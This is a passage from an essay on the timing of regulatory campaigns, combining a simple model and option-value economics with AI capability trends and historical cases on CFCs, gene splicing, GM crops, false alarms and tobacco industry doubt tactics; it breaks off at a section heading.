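In the model so far, the harm is always real. But a campaigner may raise a *false alarm*, a warning about a harm that turns out not to be real or that the public later believes wasn't real. If the campaign wins anyway, people lose a useful product or pay more for it, and get nothing in return.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the harm is real, a mistaken rule would do half as much damage as the harm would have done, and everyone will know the truth by year 3. A single attempt at year 0 is now worth only 0.045, a quarter of its former value, because half of its possible victories would produce mistaken rules. Waiting is worth 0.126, half of its former value, because the campaigner won't campaign if the harm turns out to be imaginary. If a second attempt is allowed, a campaigner who starts early now needs a d of at least 0.78.

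The next table lists the thresholds. Unless otherwise noted, they come from comparing attempts at years 0 and 3 with a single attempt at year 3.

| Assumption | Early attempt is better if d is above |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.35 |
| Evidence at year 0 is half as persuasive | 0.71 |
| Both campaigners can keep trying until year 6 | 0.50 |
| Both campaigners can afford only two attempts | 0.84 |
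| Harm has a 50% chance of being real; a mistaken rule costs half as much as the harm | 0.78 |
| The same 50% chance, but a mistaken rule costs a tenth as much as the harm | 0.44 |

The last two rows differ only in how much harm a mistake would do. Campaigners can partly control this by choosing what to ask for, since a mistaken ban that closes factories does more harm than a mistaken reporting duty that expires after three years. The 50 percent figure is harder to choose, but the record of past warnings about CFCs, gene splicing and GM crops gives some idea of how often early alarms have been wrong. People who warned about AI before its harms were visible also had to worry that they had spoken too soon.

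### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a more general account of when it is better to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered choices such as whether to develop a tract of wild land. If people preserve the land this year, they can still develop it next year, but once they develop it, they cannot get the wilderness back. Preservation therefore has an extra value whenever people expect to learn more about what the land is worth. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*, or option value.

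Suppose that developing a valley would bring $10 million in future benefits, while preserving it would bring either nothing or $16 million, with equal probability. Preservation is worth $8 million on average, so a planner who compares averages now develops the valley. A planner who waits until the value of preservation is known will develop the valley if preservation is worth nothing and preserve it if preservation is worth $16 million. Waiting therefore brings $13 million on average, $3 million more than deciding now, and is the better choice as long as it costs less than $3 million in lost income.

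Option value is the expected value of choosing after learning more, E[max], minus the expected value of the best choice made without that information, max[E]. It can't be negative, because someone with more information can always make the choice they would have made without it. Fisher admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had used the average and ignored the difference.

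Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory cannot recover the money if prices fall, so it may do better to wait and see what prices do, even if the factory looks profitable on average today. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories give the same formula. He also pointed out that waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime.

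Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives with time, whatever people decide about the land. That assumption often fails for new technologies, because somebody has to fund the studies and the company may hold the data. A campaigner who waits three years without access to the data may learn little.

Waiting also has to leave a real choice at the end. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, cites a warning from Adner and Levinthal that a step-by-step decision qualifies as an option only if the decision maker has a credible right to act later, a limited possible loss and a meaningful decision still to make. A firm that owns a building site has such a right, but a campaigner has no right to a law in year 6, and the industry will be working to make one impossible.

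The same study describes a pilot as an alternative to committing at once or waiting. A pilot costs something, but the firm learns how the technology works in its own business. Waiting keeps the firm flexible but builds no skills. A campaigner could similarly try a proposal in one city or state. Even a defeat there would give a better estimate of k and e than guessing, and would probably do less damage than a national defeat.

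### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours restraint because people can't undo the development in their example. But a rule can also be hard to undo, since a power company that has installed a filter cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. That is a reason to wait before regulating, even though irreversible harm is a reason to act early. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works out how these two reasons interact.

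In his main example, a policy costs $2 billion and stops a pollutant that causes $20 of damage per ton each year. In ten years people will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. The pollution already in the environment decays by 2 percent a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors acting now, since the policy's benefits are worth $2.5 billion. But that analysis compares acting now only with never acting. Waiting ten years, and adopting the policy only if the damage is high, is better by $87 million.

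Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the pollution decays by only 1 percent a year, so that the harm lasts longer, acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting. If the decay rate stays at 2 percent but the government can recover 90 percent of the policy's cost by repealing it, acting now is worth $98 million more. In this example, the option to repeal has value only if more than 62.5 percent of the cost is recoverable, so a token review clause would not be enough.

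Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in Pindyck's model. If the damage could turn out to be $0 or $40, with the same average of $20, waiting is worth $506 million more than acting now. People who wait will still adopt the policy if the damage turns out to be high, but they save $2 billion if it turns out to be low. The lower the damage could be, the more they would regret having paid. In a fuller version of the model, where society can act at any date, acting is the best choice under Pindyck's main assumptions only when the benefits are more than twice the cost.

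For a campaigner, the weak point in this argument is "will adopt the policy anyway". Pindyck assumes that the government can pass the policy in year 10 as easily as today, but an entrenched industry may be able to block it by then. On his figures, the option to act after bad news is worth about $587 million today. If the policy could pass now, a chance of more than about 15 percent that the industry could block it in year 10, even after the damage was known to be high, would wipe out the $87 million advantage of waiting. Many campaigners would put the chance of a block well above 15 percent.

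Pindyck also considered partial measures, assuming that each extra ton cost more to remove than the one before. If the first ton cost $4,000, waiting was better by $68 million. If it cost $1,000, an immediate partial cut was better by $76 million. So when to act depends partly on how much is done at once, and cheap first steps can be worth taking even when it is better to wait before starting an expensive programme.

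Political obstacles to repealing a rule favour waiting, just as sunk costs do. The economist Charles Sims writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility together often favour delay more strongly than irreversible damage favours action. A rule that legislators cannot easily repeal is harder to justify while the harm is uncertain, so a campaigner who starts early should probably accept an expiry date that they would refuse later.

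### Where the model breaks down

Campaigns can change both k and e, but the model treats them as rising on a fixed timetable. If an early campaign wins a disclosure rule, and the disclosed data raise k at year 3 from 0.4 to 0.6, the value of campaigning at year 3 rises from 0.252 to 0.378. If everyone waits for better evidence and nobody pays for the research, k may still be 0.2 at year 3, which would make the value 0.126, less than at the start. The inputs in the first table are therefore partly a forecast of what campaigners will do.

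A credible threat of regulation can also affect entrenchment (e). It can discourage investors from building, which keeps e low even if no law passes. It can also make firms hurry to build before a law passes, or organise politically sooner.

Events move k in jumps. If a scandal at year 3 doubles k from 0.4 to 0.8, the value of a campaign also doubles, to 0.504. If the scandal comes at year 9 instead and makes the evidence completely convincing, the value rises only from 0.048 to 0.06, because the industry can still block most proposals and it is too late to prevent most of the harm. The same event therefore adds far more to a campaign's value before the industry is entrenched, unless it is shocking enough to break the industry's alliances as well. k can also drop suddenly if a widely reported study turns out to be wrong.

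Campaigners can't choose when a scandal happens, so the possibility of one is a poor reason to campaign in year 3 instead of year 0. It is a better reason to keep an organisation running between attempts. The model leaves out the cost of doing so, as well as the money and staff time each attempt uses.

It also has no separate term for salience. A campaign could fail even when voters and officials accept its excellent evidence, because they care more about something else. The simplest correction is to lower k when people agree with the evidence but would not act on it. The measures of concern and power can help in estimating the inputs, but they don't convert into values between 0 and 1. It is more useful to try a high and a low guess for each input and see whether the preferred date changes. If it changes only with d, for example, the campaigner should find out how similar groups fared after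 losing.

### When the technology moves in months

A nine-year table suits a technology that takes decades to spread, but AI may leave much less time. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that the length of task AI models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need, and a model's figure is the length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported from tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

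If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold over the three years between the first two rows of the table. If it doubles twice as fast, it grows more than 1,000-fold. Even at the slower pace, a rule that takes one year to pass and come into force would apply to models that can handle tasks about three times as long as when the campaign began. A proposal that fails at the end of one two-year session of the US Congress and passes at the end of the next would apply to models that can handle tasks about 11 times as long as when it failed.

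The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on the test tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The task lengths were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The trend's relevance to ordinary work is more open to dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Real projects are messier than test tasks, which have clear right answers.

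The right figures for a campaigner to use depend on the harm. Job losses depend on what AI can do in real workplaces, so Naam's comparison is a reason to expect them later than the trend suggests. The comparison is less reassuring about a harm that a few people could cause with a model that succeeds only some of the time. For both kinds of harm, the doubling time measures ability, and a campaigner still has to estimate how ability affects k, e and h.

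Suppose the changes in the first table take three years instead of nine. If all three inputs speed up together, the values stay the same and the best single attempt comes at year 1 instead of year 3. But evidence may not build up as quickly. If entrenchment and preventable harm move three times as fast while k rises at its old pace, the values for years 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.18, 0.168, 0.093 and 0.024. It is then best to campaign now, even if an early failure would destroy every later chance.

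*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) draws a similar distinction for climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. For AI, the speed of learning varies with the question. Researchers can test within weeks whether a new model helps with hacking, but learning how growing up with AI companions affects children takes much longer, however fast the models improve. The case for campaigning before the evidence is in is therefore stronger for slow-acting harms, provided that the proposed rule is easy to reverse.

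The legislative calendar also limits how many times a campaign can try. Over nine years, a campaign can lose, recover and return, because there are several sessions of Congress and several elections. Over three years there are only one or two sessions, so d matters less and the quality of the first proposal matters more. It may also be better to tie a rule to what a model can do in tests than to a list of existing products, which could be out of date before the rule takes effect.

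Some forecasters expect even less time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it likely that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. If they are right, and such systems cause the harm that worries a campaigner, the later rows of the table may never be available. But a campaign that stakes its reputation on 2027 will lower its own d if the forecast is wrong. A campaigner can act on the forecast without publicly endorsing the date by asking now for rules that would be worth having even if progress were slower.

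## Acting while the harm is still a prediction: CFCs, gene splicing and GM crops

With the model's invented numbers, a campaign at year 0 has only an 18 percent chance of winning, mainly because the evidence is thin. Some real campaigns have won at that stage. Governments or scientists restricted CFCs, gene splicing and genetically modified (GM) crops before anyone could name a person these technologies had harmed. The danger from CFCs turned out to be real, the disasters people feared from gene splicing never happened, and the argument over GM crops continues.

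### How the United States banned CFC sprays

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators and later in spray cans, foam and electronics cleaning. By 1974 the CFC industry was mature. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that the chemical company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. A DuPont spokesman said that CFC-related industries accounted for more than 200,000 American jobs.

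Only the evidence was at an early stage. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that escaped CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is left unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Their argument was a prediction from laboratory chemistry and computer models.

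The two chemists then held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. They warned that a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and called for a boycott and a ban. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) point out in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that the demand covered only cosmetic and convenience sprays, such as hairspray and deodorant. These sprays produced about half of the world's ozone-destroying emissions, and few people needed them.

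CFC makers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, suggested that the chemists worked for the KGB. DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, which the company helped to fund. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

Shoppers and spray makers began turning away from CFCs before the federal government acted. In June 1975 Johnson Wax (now SC Johnson), the fifth-largest US maker of sprays, said it would drop CFCs. The company recalls that one industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study. Competitors followed, and Oregon passed the first state ban. According to an article of the time in Resources, world use of CFCs had been growing by about 10 percent a year but fell by about 15 percent from 1974 to 1975, with the entire drop in the United States. A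 1978 press release from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15*, puts emissions from sprays at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41 percent before the federal ban took effect.

Regulators took longer to persuade. NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest* lists the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rejection of the NRDC's request for action in July 1975, for lack of evidence. The National Academy of Sciences then reported that CFC emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy between 2 and 20 percent of the ozone, most likely about 7 percent, and in November 1976 the commission granted an NRDC petition. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. Past emissions should have destroyed about 0.5 percent, too little to detect against natural swings of 5 percent in either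 direction.

The Academy expected that some restrictions would be necessary but advised that the government could safely wait up to two years for better measurements. It estimated that the delay might cause fewer than five deaths a year, more than a century later. On those numbers, the option-value argument for waiting was a good one. The agencies still began to announce a phase-out within a month, but they gave up little by starting then because the rules took so long to write. They issued the ban in March 1978, and CFC production for most sprays had to stop on 15 October, about two years after the Academy's report. Campaigners who start only when the evidence has settled then have to wait for the rules as well.

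The ban exempted sprays that were hard to replace, such as some medical inhalers, and it did not touch refrigerators.

### The stall, the ozone hole and the treaty

In 1980 the EPA proposed to control the remaining uses of CFCs and eventually ban them. DuPont helped to organise a lobby group against the plan, but Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the industry hardly needed one, because the public had lost interest once CFCs were no longer used in sprays. New Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 also lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for more regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the earlier fall in CFC use.

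So the first victory reduced emissions for some years, but it also removed the use that had made people angry. A campaign that starts by restricting one use needs a way to keep attention on the others.

Diplomats kept working during the stall. The United Nations Environment Programme began drafting an agreement in 1981, and in March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, promising research and cooperation but setting no limits on CFCs. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped sharply every spring since at least 1981. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". The scientists blamed CFCs, though according to Andersen and colleagues this went beyond their evidence. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to freeze CFC production and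 then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

| Date | Step | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their paper | Laboratory work and models |
| 1975 | Companies start to drop CFC sprays; Oregon bans them | Laboratory work and models |
| March 1978 | US agencies ban most CFC sprays | The Academy supports the theory, but nobody has measured a loss |
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention | Predicted losses have shrunk |
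| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole | A large loss over Antarctica, cause unproven |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | Scientists still dispute the cause of the hole |
| March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs | Measurements confirm the role of chlorine and show losses over the northern hemisphere |

Before the ozone hole was discovered, campaigners had won a ban on one use of CFCs in a few countries and a treaty that set no limits on them. Countries agreed to binding international cuts only after the discovery, which acted as a focusing event. But the hole was damage to the atmosphere, and nobody could yet identify the extra skin cancers that were predicted, so even the Montreal Protocol came before visible harm to people.

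### Cheap substitutes, expensive substitutes and DuPont

Spray makers could switch to hydrocarbon gases, which were flammable but cheaper than CFCs, or sell pumps and roll-on sticks. The savings were large enough that Mexico's spray industry led its own transition. Because a cheap substitute was available, publicity alone brought about much of the switch away from CFCs, and the 1978 ban mostly affected companies that had not yet switched.

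Refrigeration was different because the replacements DuPont's scientists had identified by the late 1970s were either too toxic or too expensive. The company expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Refrigerator manufacturers could afford the increase, since CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But none would pay it while CFCs were still on sale, so only a rule that applied to everyone could create a market for the replacements.

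Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont changed sides because it stood to profit from international limits on CFCs. The US spray ban had left American producers with spare capacity and low prices, while European companies continued to sell CFCs for sprays. DuPont's managers also expected strict US rules, which would have hurt the company more than its foreign competitors. A global limit would treat all producers alike and favour those with the best research departments. DuPont said science alone drove its 1988 decision, but Maxwell and Briscoe date the change to 1986, when the company first supported international limits, well before scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole. It is hard to say how much profit mattered on its own, because the discovery of the hole, new internal projections of ozone loss and the threat of regulation all came within about a year.

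The industry's forecasts about substitutes were poor. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with one family of replacement chemicals, but Congress restricted them, and electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Andersen and colleagues, who worked on the phase-out, estimate that only 15 percent of former uses moved to related chemicals. For the rest, people found different technologies, contained the gases or did without. A producer may sincerely believe its product has no replacement because it looks only for another product it could sell.

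Peter Morrisette, writing in Resources in 1990, also credited the treaty to affordable substitutes, along with scientific agreement and public alarm. He doubted that the method would work as well for carbon fuels, on which the whole economy depends.

### Gene splicing: limits before an industry

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. Some worried that they might create a new germ by accident. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this basis in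 1976, before anyone was selling a product made by gene splicing. The riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the guidelines banned a few experiments.

Experts knew so little about gene splicing's risks that they disagreed about whether there was any danger at all. Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that control was still easy, because public agencies paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to their grants. Years then passed without an accident, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

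If the alarm was false, it did little harm, because it delayed some research for a few years and then the limits largely went away. They were easy to loosen because the scientists who had asked for them wanted them to be temporary and had a large part in revising them. A company has less reason to expect that rules written by its opponents will be loosened. The NIH guidelines also did not bind private companies, and the Asilomar meeting set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for a profession restraining itself than for outsiders restraining an industry.

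### GM crops: strict rules on disputed evidence

The European Union has required official approval for the release of GM organisms since 1990. The public campaign grew after 1996, when the first large shipments of GM soya arrived from the United States. That year the British government also admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, which damaged trust in official assurances about food. Environmental groups campaigned against the imports, and supermarkets began to remove GM ingredients from their own brands. Between 1998 and 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops. It introduced strict labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and since 2015 national governments have been free to ban the growing of even approved crops. European farmers grow only a little GM maize, mostly in Spain, but the EU still imports large amounts of GM animal feed.

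The companies behind the seeds were large, but Europe hardly depended on their GM products. Few European farmers had planted GM crops, and soya beans bred to survive weedkiller gave shoppers no benefit they would miss. Supermarkets could buy ordinary soya instead.

Critics think Europe's rules on GM crops were a harmful mistake. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that the GM foods then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones, and a 2010 European Commission review of EU-funded research had reached a similar conclusion. Critics also say the rules drove plant research out of Europe and denied farmers crops that need less insecticide. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg has argued that the rules also discouraged African governments from approving crops that could have helped poor farmers.

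Defenders of the campaign against GM crops reply that it concerned more than whether the food was safe to eat. They point to weeds that have become resistant to weedkiller, genes that spread to other plants, and a few companies' control over seed. They add that labels let people choose for themselves. The European Environment Agency (EEA) addressed these broader concerns in a 2013 report. According to The Nature Institute, the report contrasted "top-down" GM farming with "bottom-up" methods based on ecology.

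The critics have the better evidence on the safety of eating approved crops. The defenders' case is stronger on farming and ownership, but those effects depend on the crop and who sells it. Parson counts GM organisms among the loosely defined technologies, where rules easily hit the wrong target. Europe's rules have also been much harder to revise than the NIH guidelines. The European Commission did not propose lighter rules for some gene-edited plants until 2023, 25 years after the approvals stopped.

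### How often early alarms are false

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to find out how often governments regulate a danger that does not exist. The EEA had asked industry for examples for the first volume of its study of ignored warnings, but received none it considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as overreactions. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk was absent. They relied on reviews by international bodies where possible, then national reviews, then journal articles. Their full list breaks down as follows.

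| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | GM organisms |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

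The other three confirmed cases were food irradiation, a maize disease and swine flu. In 1976, after a swine flu outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It had vaccinated 40 million people when it suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials thought distribution would then take too long.

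Four false alarms out of 88 is a misleading error rate, because Hansen and Tickner reached a firm verdict on whether the risk was real in only 32 cases. Among those, one alarm in eight was false. If all of the unsettled warnings also turned out to be wrong, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or 56 percent. The model's 50 percent chance of a false alarm is therefore close to the pessimistic end of that range.

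The count may be too low for several reasons. It leaves out scares that did damage without any regulation, as when British parents stopped vaccinating their children against measles. A risk is classed as real even if the rule against it was far too strict. The list also omits the 1976 gene-splicing guidelines, which arguably meet the definition. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precautionary regulation, complained in an article published by Cambridge Network that the test relied on the authors' own judgement, and compared the verdict on GM crops to "the knee-jerk reaction of environmental activists". Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

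The count may also exaggerate the problem. Most of the cases came from a few works by people who thought governments regulate too much, so warnings that everyone now accepts are less likely to appear. Two of the four confirmed cases have little to do with restricting a product, since the government responded to swine flu with a vaccine and to the maize disease by having farmers plant more maize. Only the other two, saccharin and food irradiation, resemble the result of a campaign for limits. The false alarm over saccharin led Congress to require a warning label in 1977. Congress repealed the requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the way saccharin causes cancer in rats does not apply to people.

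### What a campaigner can check in advance

These cases show that an early window for action can exist, but not how often, because they were chosen for their early rules and nobody has counted the early campaigns that failed. The window didn't always depend on a weak industry. CFC makers were rich and well organised in 1974, but campaigners still won on sprays because they targeted products that customers could easily give up.

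| Condition | CFC sprays | Gene splicing | GM crops in Europe | Can a campaigner check it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few organisations can make the change | Five US producers and some large spray brands | Public research funders | Large supermarket chains | Yes |
| Users have a good substitute | Cheaper gases, pumps and sticks | Safer versions of many experiments | Ordinary soya | Mostly, by asking buyers as well as producers |
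| The first rule covers only part of the technology | Non-essential sprays | Strictest limits on the riskiest experiments | No, the rules cover the whole category | Yes, since campaigners choose their demand |
| Some firms can gain from the change | Brands that advertised CFC-free sprays | None needed | Shops that advertised GM-free food | Partly, by asking firms before going public |
| Later evidence confirms the harm | Yes | No | Disputed | No |

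The second condition, a good substitute, probably matters most, because it reduces dependence on the product and also makes a mistaken rule less damaging. Hansen and Tickner noticed the same thing about food irradiation, where better hygiene could achieve much of what the technology offered. A campaigner can investigate substitutes with a price list and a few calls to large customers. If the customers say they could switch within a year, the campaign can start with them while scientists are still debating the harm.

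## When the industry disputes the evidence: tobacco

Unlike CFC makers, who disputed a prediction about the atmosphere, cigarette makers disputed deaths that doctors could already count, for more than forty years. They had the money and customers to keep this up. According to *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion*, 47 percent of American adults smoked in 1954. The industry's critics had missed any early period when campaigning might have been easy, and they had to try one approach after another.

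### The 1950 studies and the industry's reply

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939. Stronger evidence came in 1950, when Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain compared the smoking habits of people with and without the disease. In the British study, 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men in hospital for other reasons. In 1953 Wynder and Graham's team painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice, and 44 percent of them developed cancer.

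Smokers noticed the research. *Consumption Data* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows that the average adult's consumption fell 9 percent, from 3,886 cigarettes in 1952 to 3,546 in 1954. On 15 December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* describes how they hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. On 4 January 1954 the committee published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at about 43 million people, according to *TIRC Announced*. In it, the companies questioned the research, said they believed their products were safe, and promised to pay for studies of smoking and health.

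The scientists' findings had drawn attention but had not led to regulation. Few people were calling for any yet, so the tobacco companies could respond to the medical evidence before they faced proposed legislation.

### How manufactured doubt works

*Manufactured doubt* is an industry's organised effort to make settled or strengthening evidence look uncertain. The cigarette companies' version had five parts.

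1. They welcomed the question. John Hill, the president of Hill & Knowlton, thought that denying the facts would look self-interested and that demanding more science would work better, as TobaccoTactics' *Hill & Knowlton* explains.
2. They raised the standard of proof. They called comparisons of patients mere statistics, and said that mice are not people. Nobody could ethically make people smoke for thirty years to see what happened, so no study could meet both objections.
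3. They paid for real research, much of it on other questions, such as heredity and the basic biology of cancer. The grants gave them respectable scientists to point to without settling whether cigarettes kill.
4. They supplied dissenting experts to journalists, who often gave both sides equal space.
5. They used the open question to delay decisions. Lobbyists told legislators to wait for proof, and lawyers told juries that nobody knew what had caused a particular smoker's cancer.

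Disputing the evidence is easier than campaigning on it, because campaigners have to convince enough people to pass a law, while the industry only has to keep the argument going. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* quotes the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson calling the research committee's successor the "best and cheapest insurance" the industry could buy. Doubt also appeals to smokers who find it hard to stop, because they would like to hear that the danger is unproven.

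*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that by the 1940s sugar producers had already developed many of the methods that cigarette companies used.

Some doubters were sincere, which makes the tactic hard to recognise at the time. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who also advised the British industry, suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues responded in 1959 by showing that if smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, a hidden factor could explain the whole difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a factor. An honest critic can respond to such an argument by changing position or proposing a new test. The companies' public position hardly changed in four decades, despite many new studies.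 A campaigner can check for the same pattern by asking a firm which result would change its position.

### Belief ran ahead of the law

*North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects the Gallup polls that asked Americans whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. The next table shows some of those results alongside the CDC's consumption figures.

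| Year | Believed smoking was a cause of lung cancer | Cigarettes per adult | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 39% | 3,546 | Companies publish the Frank Statement |
| 1957 | 50% | 3,755 | The American Cancer Society reports on smoking |
| 1963 | 53% | 4,345 | Consumption per adult peaks |
| 1964 | 62% | 4,194 | The Surgeon General reports |
| 1969 | 67% | 3,993 | Broadcasters carry free anti-smoking advertisements |
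| 1972 | 71% | 4,043 | Cigarette advertisements have been off the air for a year |
| 1977 | 81% | 4,043 | Berkeley, California, restricts smoking in restaurants |
| 1981 | 83% | 3,836 | A Japanese study links second-hand smoke to lung cancer |
| 1990 | 94% | 2,834 | Smoking ends on nearly all US domestic flights |
| 1999 | 92% | 2,101 | First full year after the states' settlement |

Between 82 and 90 percent of Americans knew of the reports in 1954, but belief in the link stayed close to 50 percent from 1957 to 1963. In July 1963, 22 percent rejected the link and 25 percent had no opinion. Sales recovered even though the industry had not persuaded most people that cigarettes were safe. Doubt probably wasn't the only reason, because companies were also promoting filter cigarettes, which many smokers thought were safer.

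Public concern alone did not get Congress to act or most smokers to change their habits. Eight years before Congress passed any law about smoking, half the public already believed that it caused cancer. By 1977 the share had risen to 81 percent, yet the average adult still smoked more than in 1954. Total cigarette sales kept growing with the population until 1981.

### Two national laws that suited the companies

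The second attempt came from inside the government. After health organisations pressed President Kennedy for a commission, Surgeon General Luther Terry appointed ten experts to review the evidence. He let the tobacco industry strike names from the list of candidates, which made the experts' report hard to dismiss. On 11 January 1964 they concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. According to Popular Science, Terry released the report on a Saturday to limit its effect on tobacco shares.

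The share of Americans who believed in the link rose by nine points between July 1963 and March 1964. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, soon announced that it would require health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. A Harris poll from January 1965, cited by Marist Poll, found that 62 percent of Americans favoured warning labels on packets and 29 percent opposed them.

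Congress gave the public roughly what it had asked for. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required packets to say that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". But the Act also stopped the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969, and barred states and cities from requiring their own. The companies had accepted a mild label in return for protection from stronger rules. The label also later let them tell juries that every smoker had read the warning.

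The next success was an unplanned result of broadcasting law. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission upheld a complaint from a lawyer, John Banzhaf, that stations carrying cigarette advertisements had to give free time to the other side. Stations then showed roughly one anti-smoking message for every three cigarette advertisements, and cigarette consumption per adult fell by 7 percent between 1967 and 1970. The companies then offered to stop advertising on air. Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971, so stations no longer had to carry the free messages, and most of them disappeared. Consumption per adult rose by 4 percent over the next three years.

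*U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, Blizzard's review of Gallup's data, gives a more favourable picture. The share of people who smoked fell from 43 percent in 1972 to about 28 percent in 1989, a decline that Blizzard notes began shortly after the broadcast ban. The ban may have kept some young people from starting, an effect that would take years to appear. But the immediate rise in consumption suggests that the free messages had hurt the companies more than their own advertisements had helped them.

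### From smokers' health to non-smokers' air

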